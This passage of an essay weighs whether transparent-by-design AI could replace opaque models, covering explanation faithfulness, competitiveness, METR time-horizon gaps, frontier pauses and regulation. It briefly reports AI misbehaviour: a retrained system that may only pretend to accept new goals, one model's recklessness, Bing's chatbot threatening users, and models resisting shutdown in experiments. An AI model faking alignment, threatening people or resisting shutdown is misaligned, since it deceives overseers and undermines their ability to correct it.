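Developers of a transparent system would first need to check whether its explanations are faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes research in which many incompatible explanations fitted the same small network, and some methods produced explanations even for networks with random weights. One useful control is therefore to apply a method to a random network and see whether the result looks just as convincing. *Position* (2026) recommends treating every explanation as a hypothesis that predicts when a model will fail and which changes would prevent the failure. The explanation of OpenAI's bracket circuit passed a test of this kind. The bank could test its rule list in the same way, by predicting the outcomes for unusual applicants and then running the list on them.

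The assumptions behind a system also need testing, and they can stop being true once people start using it. Lipton notes that people can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, even though this doesn't make them better able to repay a loan. If the bank published its rules, applicants could likewise learn to satisfy them without becoming better able to repay. The list would still be readable, and any proof about which applicants it accepts would still hold, but more of those applicants might fail to repay. The bank would learn this only from its repayment records.

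Finally, people have to check whether the specification matches what they want. The bank might prove that its list of rules never uses an applicant's ethnicity, while a rule about postcodes has nearly the same effect. Someone would have to compare refusals across ethnic groups to detect this. The bank, its customers and legal authorities would then have to decide which differences are unfair, and someone would have to rewrite the specification and test the new list.

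## Cost, timing and adoption

The fifth premise of the argument for replacement is that a transparent system can be ready, and developers can adopt it, in time. Even a system that passed every check could not replace opaque ones if it arrived too late or nobody chose to use it. The deadline depends on what developers are competing over.

### Three ways to lose to a rival

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three things people often mean when they call an AI system "competitive". A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, and cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run. It is date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than its rivals, or not much later.

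In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI becomes able to improve itself very quickly, and whoever owns it gains a decisive advantage. A project would lose if its system took 100 days longer to build than a rival's, even if it was twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, AI takes over the economy across several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. Being first then hardly matters, and designs spread according to their cost and performance.

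The transparent designs have different weaknesses. Weight-sparse transformers require too much compute. Steerling-8B's concept module is small, but the model performs worse than the best models of similar size. Scientist AI might do well on both compute and performance if Bengio is right, but nobody has yet funded a full-scale version, so its main problem is timing.

A design that needs more computing can also arrive later. If a developer's computing budget doubles every year, a design that needs eight times as much computing as an ordinary one will reach the same level of performance three years later.

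### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In 2019, Kokotajlo had described a related problem, in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, with Christiano's plan to start from existing methods and make them safe. Kokotajlo conjectured that the most capable AI will combine the best architectures, training objectives and data, and that a system lacking any of these will be much less competitive. If so, a developer with a safety scheme has two bad options.

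The developer can train a system within the scheme from the start, for instance by teaching an AI to win debates in front of human judges. According to the conjecture, a system trained this way will be far weaker than its rivals. Or the developer can first train the most capable system possible and then retrain it for debate, but by then the system may have goals of its own and may only pretend to accept the new ones.

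Transparent designs mostly face the first difficulty. Removing connections or sending predictions through named concepts changes the architecture or the objective, so the conjecture predicts a large penalty. The "bridges" that OpenAI's researchers built between sparse and dense models face the second difficulty, because the opaque model is built first.

One commenter replied that a developer could train an agent and a question-answerer together, so that they share what they learn and every update improves both. The commenter thought AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would probably have played nearly as well if it had also had to learn to answer questions. The commenter called this an empirical question, but reasoned that reporting what a network has already learned might take only a fixed amount of extra work.

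Steerling-8B's developers have since tried something similar with their concept module. The penalty in small models was modest unless every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Kokotajlo's conjecture therefore looks too strong for mild design changes, but it may be right about the strict ones that would help safety most.

He later accepted that the other half of the dilemma doesn't arise if the most capable AI is not an agent. A later update in the comments says that language models fresh from pretraining probably aren't agents and don't understand their situation. This makes pretraining somewhat less worrying, but developers now train these models further to carry out long tasks, and Claude Mythos 5's recklessness appeared in the fully trained model.

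### What a year's delay amounts to

METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The curve has roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

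Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If transparent systems stay L months behind, the leading models' horizon will be longer by a factor of

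2^(L/3.6)

For a 12-month delay, this is 2^3.33, or about 10. The table compares that pace with METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months.

| Delay | Gap if horizons double every 3.6 months | Gap if they double every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |

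If β is 1 and the leading model succeeds at a task half the time, a model with a tenth of the leading model's horizon would succeed about 9 percent of the time, since 1/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.09.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. That would put the gap after a year at about 8 to 13 times. It is less clear whether the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, estimated tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

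Time horizon is only one measure of capability, though, and people often misread it. It describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

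The growth rate of horizons matters more here than their absolute length because it determines the size of the gap. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. If real work follows that slower trend, the gap after a one-year delay would be less than tenfold.

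### What could narrow the gap

Designs that reuse existing methods, such as Steerling-8B and Scientist AI, can often benefit when other researchers develop faster chips or better ways to train transformers. Programmers who wrote the algorithms of intelligence by hand would benefit much less, and would fall further behind with each improvement they couldn't use.

AI systems could also do much of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

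AI labour helps transparent designs catch up only if it speeds up research on them more than research on opaque models. Suppose a transparent design needs another 12 months of research, and AI cuts this to six. If AI also doubles the pace at the frontier, opaque models will advance as far in those six months as they would otherwise have done in 12. The transparent design will be ready sooner, but the gap in capability will be the same.

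Writing proofs may be an example of this, as the verification of xv6 suggests, because a program can check every step. Inventing a new architecture requires more judgement, and AI is weaker at that. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI labour will probably make proofs cheap well before it produces a readable alternative to the transformer.

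For many uses, the gap doesn't matter much. Kokotajlo defines performance by the *relevant* tasks, and a hospital that wants to sort referral letters gains little from a model that can also write a day's worth of software. Once a transparent system sorts the letters well enough, the hospital has no reason to replace it just because frontier models improve. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to find. For that work, a readable system could be the better choice even if it made slightly more mistakes, provided they were easier to find.

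Narrow uses are the most realistic route to early adoption of transparent-by-design AI. But they do not reduce the risk from the frontier models that others keep building, which worry safety researchers most.

### How much time a pause buys

Slower progress at the frontier would give every kind of safety research more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for improving capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 30 November 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The main aims were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei calls six weeks "very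 substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The delay stops one training run while research continues, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

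Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over a competitor but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. For a transparent design that is a year behind, three days is less than 1 percent of the time it needs.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates the following median delays, with wide uncertainty.

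| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These delays are longer than the one from the pretraining pause because a waiting period slows each generation of models. But even a five-month delay would be too short for a design that is a year late. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, and says the car needs to stop.

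A lasting slowdown across the industry would narrow the gap much more. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, a 12-month delay would leave a roughly threefold gap instead of a tenfold one. This assumes that transparent research kept its pace, which depends on how the slowdown worked. Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit would most affect designs that need extra computing power, unless the rules exempted them.

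### Whether understanding would speed up capabilities first

Another worry is that the knowledge behind transparent AI could bring dangerous AI closer. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that interpretability research might become dangerous if it went well, because people who understood how a network solves problems could use this to build more capable networks, possibly before they knew how to align one. He still supported the research, but urged people not to publish findings that could significantly advance capabilities.

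The argument is stronger for some transparent designs. If programmers could write down how intelligence works, anyone who obtained their code could remove its limits. Connor Leahy expected that people could do much the same with cognitive emulation.

A reasonable reply is that AI companies are advancing very fast without much understanding, so a little more of it may not change their pace. The readable language models built so far have also been weaker than competing opaque models. But researchers haven't yet used these readable designs to explain anything complicated, and Soares's argument is about what would happen if they did.

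Another reply is that the same knowledge often improves both performance and control. In 1901 the Wright brothers stopped trusting the published data on wings, built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 shapes. Their 1902 glider flew much further than earlier ones and was the first aircraft that a pilot could steer about all three axes. They added an engine the following year. But the wind tunnel work didn't guarantee that control would come before power, and a less patient rival with the same data might have fitted the engine first.

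Keeping findings secret would also make it harder to judge whether a system is safe. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying its publication could accelerate other developers. That may have been the right decision, but it means outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Developers of a transparent system who followed Soares's advice might have to hide the details that would let other people verify its safety.

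### The case for stopping

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argue that neither route is ready and that the world should stop building more powerful AI. In a section of the book's online supplement, *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, they "strongly recommend against this entire AI paradigm". They see no reason in principle why people couldn't build an aligned superintelligence, but think it would take a much deeper understanding and different formal tools.

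They don't want to return to the hand-written AI of the 1950s to 1990s either, which they consider misguided for different reasons. So they accept a strong form of the first premise, that nobody can justify enough trust in AI built with current methods, but deny that a transparent replacement is available.

Companies have often said that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to align it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that existing models already give researchers enough to study for decades. For example, nobody fully knows why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, or why models in experiments resist being shut down. Researchers could study such cases without stronger models.

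Stopping AI development would not end empirical safety work, since Yudkowsky and Soares would have researchers do a great deal of it on existing models. The plan's weakness is that some problems may appear only in more capable systems, so decades of study could still leave people unprepared for them. People could also be unprepared if development continues, and they would have far less time to prepare.

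Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland's view is closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

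Much of this disagreement is political, and no experiment on transparent designs could settle that part. But governments might agree to a pause more easily if a readable system were clearly only two years from matching the frontier, because they would know roughly when the pause would end. Nobody can yet reliably estimate when any of the current designs would reach that point.

### Why a developer would choose the costlier system

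Suppose a company that sells medical software could switch to a transparent model for an extra $2 million a year. The switch would lower the yearly chance of a failure that causes $50 million of harm from 5 to 2 percent, preventing an average of $1.5 million of harm a year. It would also save $800,000 a year in testing and audits. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would save $2.3 million a year, more than the switch costs, and should switch. If patients and hospitals bore nine tenths of the harm, the company would save only $950,000 a year and would probably keep the opaque model.

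Making developers liable for the harm they cause could therefore change what they choose. Liability works less well for the worst cases, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe, even if a court held it responsible.

Amodei relies more on reputation. He says many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which one. He reports that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have told them. This is one executive's account of his own company, and he admits that commercial competition also discourages such practices.

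Investors didn't seem to mind the November announcement. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Michael Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading. But a six-week delay is a much smaller burden than a design that needs eight times the computing, and a reputational benefit alone seems unlikely to make up for that.

Existing law gives developers little reason to make frontier models readable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. These laws require empirical safety work and some disclosure of it, and developers can comply with opaque models.

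The laws that come closest to requiring transparent design cover particular uses. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. American lenders must tell people the specific reasons for refusing them credit. A readable model makes compliance easier, but neither rule requires one.

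Amodei's proposals for new legislation cover risk assessments, outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, a waiting period, and the pace of development. None requires a particular design. He would also let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which could matter more for transparent AI than requiring it directly. If regulators demanded more confidence than anyone could justify in an opaque model, a developer might be able to release only a transparent one, despite its cost. Lifland supports giving governments this power, but warns that disputed judgement calls look unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature.
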